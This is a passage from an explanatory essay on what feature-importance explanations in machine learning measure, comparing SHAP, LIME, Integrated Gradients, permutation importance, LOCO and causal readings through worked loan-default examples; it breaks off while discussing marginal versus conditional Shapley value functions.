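# What feature-importance explanations should measure, and whether causal methods help

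## What does a feature-importance score claim?

Feature-importance explanations are part of explainable machine learning, which aims to make trained models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to data, that takes a set of inputs, called features, and predicts an outcome. A feature-importance explanation gives each feature a number, called an importance score or attribution, for how much it matters. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these scores, and two methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). One reason is that the methods do not all measure the same thing.

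A bank that lends to private customers knows each applicant's income, savings and requested loan size. These are the features, X. Whether a borrower later defaults is the outcome, Y. The bank fits a model f to its past loans, and for a new applicant f returns a probability of default, say 12 per cent. This is the prediction, f(X). The prediction is a model's output, available on the day of the application, while the outcome is a fact about the borrower's life that becomes known months or years later. Much confusion about feature importance starts when people treat the two as the same.

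Suppose that explanation software now reports that income matters most. A reader could take this in at least three ways:

- The model uses income. If a clerk entered a different income and left the other inputs alone, the prediction would move a lot.
- Income carries information about default. Anyone who knew an applicant's income could guess better whether the applicant will repay, with or without this model.
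- Raising income would reduce default. If borrowers earned more, more of them would repay.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If a model's only input is savings, and high earners tend to save more, then income carries information about default even though the model does not use it. A model may also predict well by relying heavily on income in a population where a pay rise would prevent no defaults (a numerical example follows).

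*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual purposes of feature-importance scores as checking a model and its data, discovering unknown associations, and finding out what to change to get a better result. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example of checking. It describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The explanations highlighted words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanations therefore showed that the classifier had picked up a quirk of the dataset, which is useful for checking the model, but they don't imply that deleting the word from a message would change its writer's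 religion.

The same mistake is harder to spot with loans. Haufe and colleagues describe a bank whose explanation tool recommends "increase salary" to a rejected applicant. They write that users typically assume this change would affect the applicant's real chance of default as well as the model's output.

### Scores for one prediction and scores for the whole model

A local score describes how much a feature mattered for one prediction, such as how much income mattered for one applicant, while a global score describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. The two can differ, as Ribeiro and colleagues stress. A record of bankruptcy might decide the prediction for the few applicants who have one but add little to the model's overall accuracy because those applicants are rare.

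Four methods come up again and again in the literature, the first three local and the last global:

- LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, runs the model on many altered copies of one input, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, whose coefficients serve as the scores.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the gap between this prediction and the average prediction among the features by means of the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.
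- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input (a black image, for instance) to the actual input, averages the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has travelled.
- Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases in a dataset and records how much the model's error grows.

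### The quantity, the procedure and the number

Statisticians keep apart the quantity they want to know (the target quantity, or estimand), the procedure for estimating it, and the number that the procedure returns. Permutation importance shows the difference well, because Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, wrote the target down. They define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

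model reliance = (expected loss with the feature's value taken from an unrelated case) / (expected loss with its true value)

"Loss" is a measure of prediction error. A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the loss. The expectations are over the whole population, which the bank never sees, but the bank can scramble the income column in a sample of loans and compute the ratio there. It might get 1.8 from one sample and 2.1 from another, and both are estimates of the same population ratio.

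It is hard to say what would make a score wrong without stating what it should measure. Haufe and colleagues argue that Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, never define which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm itself defines importance. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because LIME does minimise an explicit loss. But the loss depends on how the user defines "close to the original", and Lundberg and Lee observe that LIME's settings are chosen heuristically. Changing those settings changes what the score measures as well as the estimate.

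A procedure can also estimate something other than its stated target. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional expectations, which are average predictions among cases that share the known feature values. These averages are difficult to compute, so Lundberg and Lee offer an approximation that treats the features as independent. If income and savings rise together, the approximation estimates a different quantity from the one in the definition, and more data will not remove the difference.

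### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, answers a question about sharing. Several players produce a payoff together, some combinations of players produce more than others, and they want to divide the total. For a model explanation the features are the players. A value function v states what the model's output is worth when only some of the features are known: v(S) for a set S of known features, v(∅) when none are known, v(N) when all n of them are. The score of feature i is then

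φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is what feature i adds to the set. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the Shapley value is a feature's average contribution when the features arrive one at a time in random order.

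With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

Suppose a model's average predicted risk of default is 15 per cent. For one applicant, the prediction is 11 per cent when only income is known, 9 per cent when only savings are known, and 7 per cent when both are known. Income lowers the prediction by 4 points if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, so its score is the average, −3. Savings lower it by 6 points if added first and by 4 if added second, for a score of −5. The two scores add up to the full drop from 15 to 7.

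The case for this formula rests on four axioms, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of them:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
- Null player (also "dummy"): a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

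The axioms determine how to share out v, but not which v to share out. This result therefore doesn't prove that there is one right way to score features, although many users have taken it as proof. In game theory v is part of the problem, because it is the money each group of players earns. A loan model, however, accepts only complete applications. It has no output for "income 40,000, savings blank", so somebody has to decide what should replace the blank. Suppose a different decision made the value with income alone 15 instead of 11 and left the other three values unchanged. Income's score would become −1 and that of savings −7, even though the model and the applicant are the same and all four axioms still hold.

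In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found so many versions of the Shapley value in use, with such different results, that they think the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning for model explanation. They also observe that the axioms constrain scores in terms of the value function v, not the model f. A feature that f ignores is therefore a null player only if adding it to a set of features never changes v.

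Sampling error is a separate problem from the choice of v. Computing a Shapley value exactly requires evaluating v on every subset of the features, or about a billion subsets for 30 features, so software usually estimates the value from a sample. A larger sample brings the estimate closer to the Shapley value for the chosen v, but it isn't evidence that v was a good choice.

### Seeing a value and setting it

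Answering whether a pay rise would prevent defaults requires some vocabulary from the study of causation. A structural causal model has a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes and, usually, random noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected, the flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and the meat cooks according to the flame. With the knob at 3 and everything else in order, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

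An intervention sets a variable from outside. We represent it by replacing that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. Setting the flame to 1 makes the meat rare but leaves the gas level at 3. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows that point into the flame. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(Flame = 1) for this intervention. Seeing a low flame is different, because it would be evidence that somebody had turned the knob down.

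Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, illustrate the three kinds of question in Pearl's ladder of causation with a heated flat. The first is how likely the flat is to be warm if one sees that the heating is on. The second is how likely it is to get warm if one turns the heating on. The third, a counterfactual, is what would have happened in a flat that is already warm had the heating stayed off. Answering it requires more knowledge of the mechanism than answering the other two.

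Seeing and setting give different answers when some third variable causes both of the variables of interest. Here are three small graphs that could each describe part of the lending business:

- income ← job security → default. Job security is a confounder, a common cause of the other two.
- income → savings → default. Savings are a mediator, a step through which income has its effect.
- income → approval ← collateral. Approval is a collider, a common effect of the other two.

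To illustrate confounding, suppose half of all applicants have secure jobs. Of these, 80 per cent earn a high income, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. People with secure jobs default 5 per cent of the time and everyone else 25 per cent, regardless of income. Among high earners, 80 per cent have secure jobs, so the default rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9 per cent. Among low earners it is 21 per cent, so income is a good predictor of default. Now suppose an intervention sets everyone's income to "high" without changing their job security. The default rate is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 15 per cent, and it would be the same if the intervention set everyone's income to "low". In symbols, P(default | income high) is 9 per cent and P(default | do(income high)) is 15 per cent. A model that predicts default from income alone would use income, which is appropriate for prediction, although income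 has no effect on default in this population.

The calculation for the decree controls for job security by estimating the relation between income and default separately for people with secure and insecure jobs, then averaging the results in proportion to each group's share of the population. This recovers the effect of setting income only if the bank has recorded job security. Random assignment does not need that record, because randomly assigned income has no common cause with default, but few banks can assign incomes at random.

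Controlling for more variables can distort an estimate, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect under study. If income acts partly through savings, for example, comparing people with equal savings leaves that part out. Controlling for a collider creates an association where there was none. Suppose high income and good collateral are independent, each with probability one half, and a bank approves anyone who has at least one of them. Half of the approved borrowers with high income have good collateral, but all of those with low income do, because they would not have been approved without it. A bank that studies only its approved loans will therefore find that income and collateral are negatively related.

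### The model's mechanism and the world's

The loan example involves two causal systems. One is the model, which turns inputs into a prediction. The other is the world, where people find jobs, earn, save and sometimes default. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) formalizes this separation by giving each feature two variables, one for its true value in the world and one for the value that enters the algorithm. The two are equal in ordinary use, but anyone with access to the model can enter an income other than the applicant's true one. Working out how such a change affects the prediction requires only one causal fact, that the inputs determine the output. How income, savings and default affect each other in the world makes no difference.

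Let the model be

predicted risk (per cent) = 30 − 0.2 × income − 0.5 × savings

with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 gets a predicted risk of 17 per cent. If she writes 50 on the form in place of 40, the prediction falls to 15. If she really earns 50 and puts 2 of the extra 10 into savings, it falls to 14, because her income has affected another input on its way to the model. Her actual chance of default is a further matter, and nothing in the formula settles it. If job security alone drives default, as in the confounder example, the rise in pay leaves it where it was. Haufe and colleagues give a medical case of the same kind: where a genetic condition causes a symptom and a model detects the condition by that symptom, treating the symptom changes the model's output and does nothing for the condition.

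The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse the model with the world. Writers on SHAP often call scores "interventional" when they come from setting the model's inputs, and a reader could easily take the word to mean a change in the applicant's life. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Janzing and colleagues hold that a score can be causal without such assumptions. The two claims are compatible as long as the first is about the world and the second is about the model.

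## Which quantities can an importance score measure?

It is easier to say what it would mean for a feature not to matter at all than to say how much it matters. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, start from there. Statisticians test for an effect against a null hypothesis, the statement that the effect is absent. In the same spirit, a "null importance" is an exact statement of what it takes for a feature to be irrelevant. Here are the main versions, with X₋ⱼ standing for all the features other than Xⱼ:

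- Functional: changing xⱼ alone never changes the output of the prediction function f. Formally, f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for some function g and every possible input x. This definition involves no data.
- Marginal statistical: someone who knows nothing else learns nothing about the outcome from Xⱼ. Y and Xⱼ are independent, written Y ⊥ Xⱼ.
- Conditional statistical: someone who already knows all the other features learns nothing more about the outcome from Xⱼ, written Y ⊥ Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ.
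- Risk-based: the lowest expected loss that a given class of models can reach is the same with Xⱼ as without it.
- Causal: setting Xⱼ to one value or another makes no difference to the distribution of the outcome, so P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every x.

"Income matters most" can be read in three ways. If it means that the model uses income, it contradicts the functional null. If it means that raising income would reduce default, it contradicts the causal null. If it means that income carries information about default, it could contradict any of the other three nulls, depending on what else the reader knows and which models the bank is willing to fit.

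The functional null also has a local form, which requires only that f not depend on the feature for inputs close to a given one. Suppose a model adds a surcharge for loans above 100,000 and otherwise does not use loan size. For an applicant who wants 20,000, loan size is irrelevant locally but not globally.

### When the definitions agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove four results that link pairs of these definitions. The conditions in these results are sufficient but not necessary, so two definitions may also agree when the conditions don't hold.

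The marginal and causal nulls are the same when Xⱼ is assigned at random, as in a randomised trial, because P(Y | Xⱼ = x) then equals P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x)). They differ in the job-security example, where income predicts default but does not affect it.

The risk-based and conditional nulls coincide if the class of models is rich enough and the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only predicting the outcome's true distribution minimises the expected loss. Squared error isn't strictly proper, because any predicted distribution with the correct average minimises it. If self-employment makes repayments more variable without changing their average, it is conditionally relevant but doesn't lower the best achievable squared error. If the model class is too narrow, a conditionally irrelevant feature can still lower the best achievable loss. Let X₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, let X₂ =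 X₁², and let the outcome equal X₂. X₁ determines X₂, so X₂ is conditionally irrelevant. But a linear model predicts the outcome perfectly with X₂, and without it can do no better than predict the average.

The functional and conditional nulls coincide under much stricter conditions. The outcome must equal f(X) exactly, f must be smooth enough in Xⱼ, and Xⱼ must still be able to vary when the other features are fixed. Hardly any loan model predicts the outcome exactly, so the fact that a model ignores income doesn't normally imply that income would add no information, or vice versa.

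By the last result, if Xⱼ is independent of the other features taken together, then conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. The converse is false. For example, suppose two fair coins are flipped independently and Y is 1 if exactly one lands heads (the XOR function). Each coin is marginally irrelevant, because the chance that Y = 1 is one half however that coin lands. But each coin is conditionally relevant, because once the other coin is known, it determines Y. An analyst who screened features one at a time would therefore discard both coins.

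### Redundant copies and intermediate steps

Suppose a dataset contains the same quantity twice, so that X₁ always equals X₂, and a model averages the two copies, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2. Neither copy adds information to the other, so both are conditionally irrelevant. Both are still functionally relevant, because changing either one alone changes the output. For example, f(0, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 1. Inputs like (2, 0) never occur in the data, so no dataset in which X₁ always equals X₂ could distinguish this model from one that uses only x₂.

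*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) defines a "structural importance" that avoids impossible inputs. A feature is structurally important if no function of the other features can match the best prediction function on the cases that actually occur. If two features are copies of each other, neither is important by this definition, however the model uses them.

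Causal and conditional importance differ when X affects Y only through a mediator M, as in the chain X → M → Y. Intervening on X changes Y, so X is causally relevant, but X doesn't help predict Y once M is known. For example, if higher income reduces defaults only by increasing savings, then income won't improve the predictions of a bank that already records savings, even though a pay rise would prevent defaults.

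### Several scores for the same feature

These differences can be large even when the model is perfect and the data unlimited. Suppose a bank wants to predict how much a borrower will repay. It has the income on the borrower's tax return, X₁, and the deposits into the borrower's current account, X₂. In standardised units both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and

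Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

where the noise is independent of both features and has variance σ². The bank's model is the best possible one, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, with an expected squared error of σ². The variance of f(X) is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, which is all the variation in repayment that the two features can explain. How important is X₁?

One answer comes from leaving X₁ out and refitting the model, a method called leave one covariate out, or LOCO. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, write it as

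LOCOⱼ = E[loss of the model refitted without Xⱼ] − E[loss of the full model]

Without X₁, the best guess at its value is 0.9X₂, so the best prediction of Y is 1.9X₂. This prediction misses by X₁ − 0.9X₂ plus noise, which has variance 0.19 + σ², so losing X₁ raises the squared error by 0.19 on average. More generally, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) show in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that under squared error LOCO equals E[Var(f(X) | X₋ⱼ)], the average variance left in the best prediction f(X) when only Xⱼ is unknown.

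The LOCO score is the one to use when deciding whether to collect a feature. If the bank already sees deposits and would have to pay somebody to verify tax returns, adding the returns would explain a further 0.19 out of 3.8, or 5 per cent of the explainable variation. But LOCO scores do not sum to the total explainable variation. Deposits and tax returns each score 0.19, while dropping both loses the full 3.8.

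Permutation importance keeps the model fixed and shuffles the income column. Each borrower is given another borrower's income, X₁′, so the model predicts X₁′ + X₂. The prediction error is X₁ − X₁′ plus noise, with variance 1 + 1 + σ², so the mean squared error rises by 2. (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici use the ratio of the errors instead of the difference.) Part of the gap between 2 and 0.19 is a matter of convention, because the shuffled error includes the variance of both incomes. Halving the score corrects for this and gives 1. The rest of the gap, from 1 to 0.19, comes from the correlation.

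The permutation score suits someone who runs the model as it is and wants to know how much worse its predictions would be if the income feed began delivering the wrong borrowers' figures. The bank could use it to decide which inputs to check most carefully. However, the score depends partly on borrowers unlike those in the real data. The gap between income and deposits, X₁ − X₂, has a variance of 0.2 in the real data and 2 after shuffling, so many shuffled cases combine a high income with tiny deposits. The formula f = x₁ + x₂ is assumed to be correct for such cases, but a real model would have been trained on almost none of them and could return anything.

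A third quantity is the variance that X₁ explains alone. If the bank knows only the tax return, its best prediction is 1.9X₁, which has variance 1.9² = 3.61, or 95 per cent of the variance that both features explain together. Burk and colleagues think this kind of score is rarely useful, because there are better methods for studying the association between one feature and the outcome. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend it for screening, for judging a cheap measurement on its own, and for finding a proxy when the full set of features is unavailable. A bank that wanted to cut its application form to a single question would need this score rather than LOCO, which would be badly misleading.

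A fourth answer is a Shapley value that values each set of features by the variance it explains. X₁ adds 3.61 when it comes first and 0.19 when it comes second, so it scores 1.9, the average of the two. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen prefer this measure when several correlated measurements reflect the same underlying thing and the credit has to be divided among them.

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

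| Correlation | LOCO | Permutation importance | Variance explained alone | Shapley value | Explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2 | 3.61 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 2 | 3.96 | 1.99 | 3.98 |

The model has the same coefficients in every row. When the features are independent, the choice of quantity hardly matters here, apart from the factor of 2. As the correlation grows, LOCO falls towards zero, the variance explained alone approaches the total, and permutation importance does not change.

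Low LOCO scores are also hard to distinguish from noise. Raskutti and colleagues ran simulations with six informative features and twelve noise features. When the informative features came in nearly identical pairs, their estimated LOCO scores were about as small as those of the noise features.

### Disentangled feature importance

Du and colleagues think LOCO is suitable for choosing features but not for describing which measurements carry the predictive signal. For the second purpose, they propose a three-step method called disentangled feature importance.

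First, replace the correlated features with the same number of independent variables, Z₁, Z₂ and so on. Second, compute a LOCO score for each of these, which is unproblematic because they share no information. Third, pass the scores back to the original features according to how strongly each feature responds to each Z. In symbols,

φ(Xₗ) = Σⱼ E[ Var(η(Z) | Z₋ⱼ) × (∂Sₗ/∂zⱼ)² ]

where η(z) is the average outcome given Z = z, and Sₗ(z) is the average value of feature Xₗ given Z = z.

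In the repayment example, one can write X₁ = 0.847Z₁ + 0.531Z₂ and X₂ = 0.531Z₁ + 0.847Z₂, which gives both features a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then X₁ + X₂ = 1.378(Z₁ + Z₂), so each Z has a score of 1.378² = 1.9. The squared weights of Z₁ and Z₂ in X₁ are 0.718 and 0.282, so the score of X₁ is 0.718 × 1.9 + 0.282 × 1.9 = 1.9. This agrees with both the Shapley value and a formula that Genizi published in 1993 for dividing the explained variance of a linear regression. The new method extends Genizi's formula to nonlinear relationships.

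There are many ways to write correlated features in terms of independent ones, and the scores depend on the choice. Suppose two features are identical, X₁ = X₂ = U, where U is normally distributed with variance 1, and Y = X₁ + X₂ plus noise. The explainable variance is 4. Du and colleagues set Z₁ = U and make Z₂ irrelevant, which gives each feature a score of 4, so the scores add up to twice the explainable variance. Writing U as (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 instead gives each feature a score of 2 for the same data.

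Du and colleagues accept this dependence. They choose the representation by optimal transport, which looks for the way to turn one distribution into another that minimizes a cost function. They describe their method as a family of target quantities, one for each choice of cost function, reference distribution and degree of smoothing. They also warn that a high score does not justify keeping a feature in a model, since several features may carry the same signal.

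### The model, the learning procedure and the population

So far we have assumed that the bank's model is the best possible one. Real models fall short of this, so it matters what a score describes. Burk and colleagues distinguish between one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the real-world process that generates the data.

Suppose a second bank predicts the same repayments with f(x) = 1.9x₁, ignoring deposits. If the noise has variance 1, this model's expected squared error is 1.19, compared with 1 for the full model. But the permutation importance of income is 7.22 in the second bank's model and 2 in the first's, and the importance of deposits is 0 in the second bank's model and 2 in the first's. Each number is correct for its own model. An auditor of the second bank needs the 7.22 and the 0, but an economist would be wrong to conclude from them that deposits are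 unrelated to repayment.

Scores for a learning procedure are averages over the models it would produce from different samples of the same size. The lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep only one of a group of highly correlated features. If it kept income in half of the samples and deposits in the other half, the average score for income would be about half its score in the models that kept it, and no single model would have that score. The average is useful to someone choosing a training method, who may not want a procedure that keeps switching features.

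The population is the hardest of the three to study, because nobody has the best possible model. Analysts approximate it with the strongest models they can train. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, work out how far off this leaves a LOCO score. Under squared error,

fitted LOCO − population LOCO = D(reduced model) − D(full model)

where D is the average squared distance between a fitted model's predictions and the best possible predictions from the same features.

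In the repayment example, the population value is 0.19. If the reduced model's distance is 0.02 and the full model's is 0.25, because it has more to learn, the fitted score is 0.19 + 0.02 − 0.25 = −0.04. The negative score means that the reduced model predicts better than the full one, even though the feature carries information. If the two distances are equal, they cancel and the fitted score equals the population value, even when both models are inaccurate. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) likewise traces errors in importance estimates to a trained model's excess risk, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible. Some of that excess arises because the class of models cannot represent the true relationship, and some comes from random variation in the training sample.

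The fitted and population scores converge if both distances shrink fast enough as data accumulate. Zhao and Williamson compared two methods, one for each target, on data about how well the antibody VRC01 neutralises different HIV strains. Both methods ranked the same three groups of viral features among the most important. In their simulations, the two methods agreed most closely when the type of model suited the process that generated the data, but an analyst working with real data can't directly check whether it does.

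### Why zero need not mean irrelevant

A feature can also score zero even though it matters under the definition of importance the method is meant to use. This happens when the method adds up positive and negative effects and they cancel out.

Suppose a model uses two facts about each applicant, whether she is self-employed and whether she has savings. In the population each holds for half of the applicants, independently of the other. These are the predicted risks of default:

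| | No savings | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 14% | 8% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 6% |

The average prediction is 12 per cent. For a self-employed applicant with savings, the prediction is 13 per cent if only her employment status is known, 7 per cent if only her savings are known, and 6 per cent if both are known. Self-employment raises the prediction by 1 point if it is added first and lowers it by 1 point if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. Her savings have a Shapley value of −6 points, which is the whole difference from the average. Yet if she were employed, the model would predict 8 per cent instead of 6. Because the features are independent, these numbers are the same whether the missing feature is filled in from its overall distribution or from its distribution given the other feature.

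Slopes can cancel in the same way in Integrated Gradients, which averages them along the path from the baseline to the input. If f = x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂ and x₁ goes from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the input, the slope with respect to x₁ falls steadily from +1 to −1 and averages zero. The zero score correctly reflects that x₁ contributes nothing to the difference in output between the two endpoints. But an applicant with x₁ = 0.5 and the same x₂ would get a different output.

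The implication does hold in reverse. If f ignores a feature along the whole path, the feature's Integrated Gradients score is zero. If a feature adds nothing to any set of other features, its Shapley value is zero by the null-player axiom, but this condition must hold for every set. In a lemma about causal Shapley values, Raskutti and colleagues assume irrelevance for every set, but the formula they display requires only that setting the feature by itself changes nothing, which is not enough. With the two coins, setting one of them leaves the average of Y at one half, but its Shapley value is ¼ or −¼ because it decides the outcome once the other coin is known.

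Raskutti and colleagues say they know of no evidence that scores commonly cancel in practice, and an exact zero like the one above requires a coincidence. Partial cancellation, which leaves an important feature with a small score, requires much less of a coincidence.

When Shapley values are built on the best achievable loss, a feature's contributions can't cancel out, because an extra feature never makes the best possible prediction worse. Every contribution is zero or positive, so a Shapley value of zero means that the feature adds nothing to any set of other features. The weakness of these scores is that a redundant feature can get a positive one. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give the example Y = ZW plus noise, where Z and W are independent and a third feature, Q, is an imperfect copy of Z. Q adds nothing when Z and W are both known, but it improves the prediction when only W is known. If the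 correlation between Q and Z is 0.9, Q's Shapley value is 0.135 out of an explainable variance of 1. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen don't regard this as an error, since the Shapley value is meant to share credit with proxies, but the positive score doesn't show that the bank needs Q.

### Many questions and no default

Raskutti and colleagues hold that two methods may disagree because each measures something different, and they don't look for a universally correct definition of importance. In their example, they used a random forest to classify 461 breast tumours of two types from 300 molecular measurements. Integrated Gradients gave a high score to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probability switches rapidly as its level changes. Knockoffs, a method that tests for conditional relevance by comparing each feature with a synthetic stand-in, did not detect that the protein added anything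 to the other measurements. For one microRNA the pattern was reversed. A biologist interested in sharp changes in the prediction would follow up the protein, while one who wanted information that no other measurement carries would follow up the microRNA. Nobody knows the right answers for these tumours, so the example can't establish that either method measured what it was meant to measure, but it shows how much the choice of quantity can affect what a laboratory does next.

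Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue for pluralism by comparing explanations to summary statistics. The mean reduces a distribution to one number, and they argue that an explanation is similarly a "statistic of a function", meaning a rule that takes a function, a distribution of inputs and possibly a single data point, and returns a short list of numbers. SHAP and LIME scores fit this description, and so do error rates and measures of fairness. It would make no sense to run a benchmark to find out whether the mean or the median summarizes a distribution better. People learn what each is good for, and Bordt and colleagues want them to do the same with explanations.

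They are more critical of existing methods than Raskutti and colleagues are. In their view, a statistic has an interpretation only if it captures some intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. When mathematicians in the 1930s tried to define computable functions, their different definitions turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that they had captured the idea. Attribution methods are all meant to capture which features are important for a prediction, but they give different results, so they can't all have succeeded. One consequence is that people misread scores of zero, concluding that a feature is irrelevant, or that a classifier is fair because a legally protected attribute such as ethnicity scores zero.

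Even the requirement that an attribute be irrelevant is ambiguous. Raskutti and colleagues point out that common definitions of fairness correspond to different null hypotheses. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the attribute, whereas counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute not change the distribution of predictions. A bank could satisfy one definition and violate the other.

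One objection to pluralism is that it leaves users without a default. Most people who open an explanation tool have not chosen a target quantity and don't know that they need one. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, also wants to define explanations as statistical quantities, but she observes that this allows infinitely many ways of measuring importance, and she lists the purpose of explanations among the problems that statistics alone will not solve. Bordt and colleagues concede that explanations will mainly help people with training. That is little help to a loan officer whose software displays a single bar chart of a default quantity chosen by its developers.

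One way to choose a quantity is to start from the decision it will inform. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do this when they match one quantity to screening, another to buying data and another to dividing credit. This approach works when there is a decision to make, but less well when an analyst is only exploring a dataset.

The objection is a good argument for better guidance, but it doesn't show that one quantity is right for everyone. The repayment example suggests that any single default would mislead somebody. Income and deposits would each account for 5 per cent of the explainable variance under LOCO, which makes them look almost worthless, but for 95 per cent if the default were the variance each feature explains on its own. The Shapley value would give each of them half, the same as for two independent features that explained 1.9 each, so a reader could not tell whether either feature could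 replace the other.

Reporting both LOCO and the variance a feature explains alone would be a reasonable default for readers who want to learn about the outcome. A LOCO of 0.19 with 3.61 for the variance explained alone indicates that two features largely duplicate each other. Each of the two coins explains no variance alone but has a LOCO of 0.25, the whole variance of Y, which indicates that they work only in combination. The pair would not help an applicant who asks what the bank's model did with her income or what a pay rise would do for her, because neither number describes a particular model's behaviour or the effect of an intervention.

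## What should replace a feature that is left out?

Permutation importance and Shapley values both compare a model's predictions with and without a feature. A loan model needs a value in every field, so an analyst who wants to treat savings as unknown has to substitute another number, or try many and average the results. LOCO avoids this step by refitting the model without savings, but its score then compares two models instead of describing one.

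The value function used to compute a Shapley value includes a rule for replacing missing features, and three such rules are common. In the formulas below, S is the set of known features, x_S is their values in the case being explained, and "rest" is the set of missing features.

- The baseline value function takes the missing values from one fixed reference input x′, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).
- The marginal value function draws them from their overall distribution, whatever the known values are, and averages: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
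- The conditional value function averages over cases that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The loan model from earlier predicts a risk of 30 − 0.2 × income − 0.5 × savings, and one applicant has an income of 40. In this example, the reference input has no savings, applicants have average savings of 14, and applicants with an income of 40 have average savings of 8. When only her income is known, the baseline rule gives a risk of 22 per cent, the marginal rule 15 and the conditional rule 18. The marginal and conditional rules agree if the features are independent, but features in real data rarely are.

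### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The smallest example that separates the two rules is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second, f(x) = x₁. Let both features be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, let their correlation be 0.8, and let the case to be explained be x = (1, 1). These are the values of all four sets of known features:

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
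|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only one row differs. Under the marginal rule, knowing x₂ says nothing about x₁, so the expected output stays at 0. Under the conditional rule, cases with X₂ = 1 have an average X₁ of 0.8. The Shapley values follow from the two possible orders:

- Marginal: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.
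- Conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 and φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4.

So the second feature gets 40 per cent of the credit for a prediction that doesn't depend on it. The result can look odder still at x = (0, 1), where the prediction equals the average, 0, and there is nothing to explain. The conditional scores are −0.4 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, because knowing x₂ raises the expected output to 0.8 and knowing x₁ brings it back to 0. The marginal scores are both 0.

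### The argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues think the conditional scores in examples like this are a mistake. Their reason is causal and builds on their distinction between an applicant's true features and the values that enter the algorithm.

Suppose that somebody sets the income field to 40. This cuts the link between the applicant's true income and the field. No link runs from the income field to the savings field, so the savings field still contains whatever the applicant's true savings are. Across the population, then, the fields that nobody has set keep their ordinary joint distribution. Averaging the model's output over that distribution gives

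E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

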